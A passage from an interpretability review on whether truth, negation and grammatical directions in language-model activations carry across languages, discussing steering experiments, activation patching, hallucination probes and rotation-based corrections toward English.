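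Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders to find features for number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Many of these features were active in several languages. When the researchers removed only the multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers for the grammatical concepts fell to near chance in every language, so the classifiers must have relied on shared features. Other researchers have reported a refusal direction that works across languages.

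### Negation directions

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied negation in six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote sentence pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight" in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they averaged the difference between the activations for the negated and affirmative sentences over 150 pairs. This average gives a direction for whether a sentence is negated, not whether it is true.

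They then added or subtracted this direction while the model translated new sentences. They counted an intervention as successful if the translation gained or lost its negation but kept its other content and stayed in the requested language. The English direction added a negation in 48 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and language, and removed one in 77 to 99 percent. Random directions typically succeeded 0 percent of the time. In three of the models, they also tried the English direction on Indonesian and on three languages that don't use the Latin alphabet (Russian, Hindi and Arabic), and it succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.

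The directions themselves were less alike than these success rates suggest. Cosines between languages ranged from 0.48 to 0.82 (angles of 61 to 35 degrees). If the two directions in a pair are equally long, their general component is 1.7 to 3.2 times as long as the language-specific one. Steering can succeed despite such angles because Nguyen and colleagues added two to six times the natural difference between negated and affirmative sentences. Adding four times that difference along a direction 61 degrees from the target language's own still moves the activation almost twice the natural difference along the target language's direction.

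Weak transfer doesn't always mean that a concept's direction differs between languages, because steering can also be weak within a language. Adding a negation worked least well in Vietnamese, but in Gemma-3-1B even the Vietnamese direction succeeded only 65 percent of the time. Across layers, steering worked better between languages where it also worked better within a language. The French direction in Llama-3.1-8B is a clearer case of poor transfer, since it removed 95 percent of negations in French but only 43 percent in English, 61 percent in Vietnamese and 49 percent in Chinese.

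According to Nguyen and colleagues, the earlier study by Brinkmann and colleagues found that languages shared negation features only weakly. Nguyen and colleagues found single features that controlled negation in all four languages, but how well these features worked depended on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen feature responded less often to negation in Vietnamese. Subtracting it removed 57 percent of Vietnamese negations, compared with 82 to 92 percent in the other three languages.

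### Changing the concept but not the language

Copying activations from one prompt into another can show whether a model represents a concept separately from the language of its reply. In one experiment in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), a source prompt asked for the Italian translation of a German word, and a target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning. The researchers copied the activation at the source prompt's last token into the target prompt, trying different layers, and measured which word the model then predicted.

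If the source word means "book" and the target word means "lemon", there are four main possibilities.

| Predicted word | What the copied activation changed |
|---|---|
| "Lemon" in Chinese | Neither the concept nor the language |
| "Lemon" in Italian | Only the language |
| "Book" in Chinese | Only the concept |
| "Book" in Italian | Both |

The researchers used 200 pairs of prompts and concluded that models have language-agnostic representations of concepts. They also copied source activations into a prompt that repeats words, which leads the model to repeat whichever concept the activation represents. The results agreed with the first experiment.

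These experiments replace a whole activation, so they don't show that a concept lies along the same direction in every language. They also concern the meanings of single words, and a model could represent those the same way across languages without using the same direction for truth.

### Detecting wrong answers in a new language

Most cross-language work related to truth is on hallucination detectors, which predict from activations whether an answer is wrong. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested how well such detectors transfer between English and Arabic in six models. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that, in four models, detectors trained on English did much worse in other languages than detectors trained in those languages. *Shared Doubt* (2026) appears to conflict with this result. It reports that a linear probe trained in one language could predict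 whether answers were correct in unseen languages, including some with different scripts.

These findings may be compatible because the studies compare their probes with different baselines. *Shared Doubt* found that its probe outperformed other ways of estimating confidence, but the probe could do so and still perform much worse than one trained in the target language.

In the low-resource study, detectors trained on several languages together performed nearly as well as detectors trained on each language separately, so the activations in those languages must contain information about errors. It is unclear why the English detectors failed. The direction may differ between languages, which would hurt any measure of performance, or the activations may be offset, which would hurt only measures that depend on a threshold. Like any probe trained on a mixture of contexts, the multilingual detector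 could be combining several language-specific signals.

Labels are also hard to compare across languages. If each language's test set contains the model's own answers, the model may make different kinds of mistakes in a language it knows less well. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) holds the answers fixed by translating English questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic and keeping the original labels. But a model may then not know in Amharic that an answer is wrong, even if it knows this in English. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reads activations at the end of the question, before any answer appears, so its probes can detect whether a model is likely to know the answer but not whether a given statement is true.

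Text that mixes languages is even harder, because it isn't obvious which language's mean to subtract. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trains probes on Hindi or English and tests them on Hinglish, which combines the two.

### The same claims in eight languages

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) studied judgements of truth directly. They gave eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. The claims, such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming", follow templates, and half are false. Each prompt asked in the claim's language whether the claim was true, but the model had to answer with the English word "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers scored each claim by how strongly the model preferred "TRUE".

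The table summarises their scores for the individual models.

| Language | Script | Average AUROC over eight models | Lowest AUROC in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| German | Latin | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Polish | Latin | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Portuguese | Latin | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Turkish | Latin | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.79 | 0.66 |
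| Arabic | Arabic | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Script alone doesn't explain the differences, because Russian did as well as Polish, and Turkish did about as badly as Chinese. The gaps were largest in the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-32B, no language was more than 0.023 below English.

Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language to test whether the activations contained more information than the models' answers showed. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in other languages. In Arabic, Llama-3.2-3B's answers were almost at chance, with an AUROC of 0.523, while a probe reached 0.871. Averaged over all the models, the AUROC of the answers was 0.046 lower outside English. The researchers attribute 0.026 of this gap to a weaker truth signal, which also lowers the probes' scores, and the rest to the models using the signal less outside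 English.

### Shifting and rotating towards English

Ahmad and colleagues then tried to repair the answers by moving the activations of other languages towards their English counterparts. They recorded the activation just before the answer for 750 of the claims and subtracted each language's mean. They put the results for one language in the rows of a matrix A and those for the same claims in English in the rows of B. The rotation R that brings the two closest together minimises the total squared difference between AR and B. If the singular value decomposition of AᵀB is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. (Strictly, R may also include a reflection.)

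In the 90-degree example above, subtracting the mean puts the average true statement at (0, 1). A clockwise quarter turn then moves it to (1, 0), its position in English. Ahmad and colleagues applied their rotations at up to three layers for each language, mostly in the upper middle of the network, and added the English mean. They tested this method on the other 750 claims.

| Change to the activations | Average AUROC outside English |
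|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift to the English mean | 0.834 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |

A shift would not change the AUROC of a probe that reads one layer. Here the shift raised the AUROC because later layers respond nonlinearly to the shifted activation. A language's offset can therefore affect both how well a model judges claims and where a probe's threshold should be.

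The larger gain from rotation suggests that angles differ between languages, but it doesn't prove that the truth direction itself differs. The rotation acts on every feature, so it could help by moving an interfering feature, such as the topic, away from the direction the model uses for its answer. It may also correct a mismatch between the language of the question and the English answer words, "TRUE" and "FALSE". A question in Arabic may make the model more likely to answer in Arabic, and moving its activations towards English could strengthen its preference for one of these words over the other. Repeating the experiment with answer words in each language would test this second explanation.

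In Mistral-7B, the correction raised the AUROC for Portuguese from 0.646 to 0.896, well above the English score of 0.834. If the correction only moved Portuguese activations to their English positions, we wouldn't expect Portuguese to score higher than English. However, the researchers chose the layers for each language using truth labels and did no comparable tuning for English.

An earlier version of the paper blamed the poor answers on the truth direction being nearly perpendicular to the direction the model uses for its answer. Ahmad and colleagues withdrew that explanation after finding an angle of about 90 degrees in every language, including English. Even at such an angle, the answer direction can separate true from false statements well, because separation depends, as with any probe, on the gap between the average true and false scores relative to their spread. For example, if the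 cosine were 0.05, the average true and false activations were 80 apart, and the scores had a spread of 1, the gap would be 4 and the AUROC would be 0.998.

### The choice of layer

An English probe might also transfer better at some layers than at others. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues trained probes to predict the difficulty of mathematics problems translated into 21 languages. Probes in later layers were highly accurate in the language they were trained on but transferred less well to other languages than probes in early layers did.

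If truth behaved in the same way, choosing the layer where an English probe is most accurate would be a poor way to find a direction that transfers. But Ahmad and colleagues' truth probes did worse in early layers. Outside English, their AUROC was about 0.76 in the lowest 30 percent of the network, compared with about 0.90 higher up. The best layer for transfer may therefore be in the middle, after truth becomes readable but before the representations become more specific to each language.

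### Turned direction or missing knowledge

A probe may also fail because the model doesn't know the fact in the new language. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 open models on questions from TruthfulQA in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The models were most truthful in English and least in Basque, which has the fewest resources of the five, though the gaps were smaller than the researchers had expected. Questions about universal knowledge caused fewer problems across languages than questions whose answers depend on time or context.

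Sometimes a low score in one language has a much simpler cause. In an early run by Ahmad and colleagues, DeepSeek-67B scored 0.501 in Chinese and 0.517 in Russian because the software that splits text into tokens had discarded all non-Latin characters, so the model never received the claims. After the researchers fixed this, the scores rose to 0.855 and 0.876.

To tell whether the truth direction has turned or the truth signal is weak or missing, researchers could apply an unchanged English probe and a retrained one to the same claims, as proposed earlier for other contexts. They could then repeat the test using only claims that the model judges correctly in both languages. If the English probe still fails on those claims, the cause can't be that the model lacks the knowledge.

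Ahmad and colleagues tested probes trained in each language but didn't apply the English probe to the other languages. Their results therefore show that the truth signal exists in all eight languages, but not how much of it lies along the English direction.

### Language combined with negation

The template claims in *Fair Fact-Checking* are all affirmative, so they can't show whether a truth direction that works for affirmative statements in another language flips on negated ones. Nguyen and colleagues varied both language and negation, but they steered translations and didn't probe truth. A model could represent the presence of a "not" the same way in two languages but combine it with the claim at different layers.

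A more complete test would fit Bürger and colleagues' two directions, t_G and t_P, to English statements, then apply both to affirmative and negated statements in another language. If the two directions are at right angles, these are the main possibilities:

| In the new language | AUROC along English t_G: affirmative, negated | AUROC along English t_P: affirmative, negated |
|---|---|---|
| Truth lies in the same plane, and the model has combined the negation with the claim | High, high | High, near 0 |
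| Truth lies in the same plane, but the model hasn't yet combined them | About 0.5, about 0.5 | High, near 0 |
| The plane has turned to a right angle with the English one | About 0.5, about 0.5 | About 0.5, about 0.5 |

The middle row is plausible for languages that a model knows less well. If weaker models combine a "not" with a claim in later layers, a model may also do this later in its weaker languages. Repeating the test at each layer would show whether t_G starts to work later in the network, which would mean that the English truth direction holds in that language, but only from a later layer.
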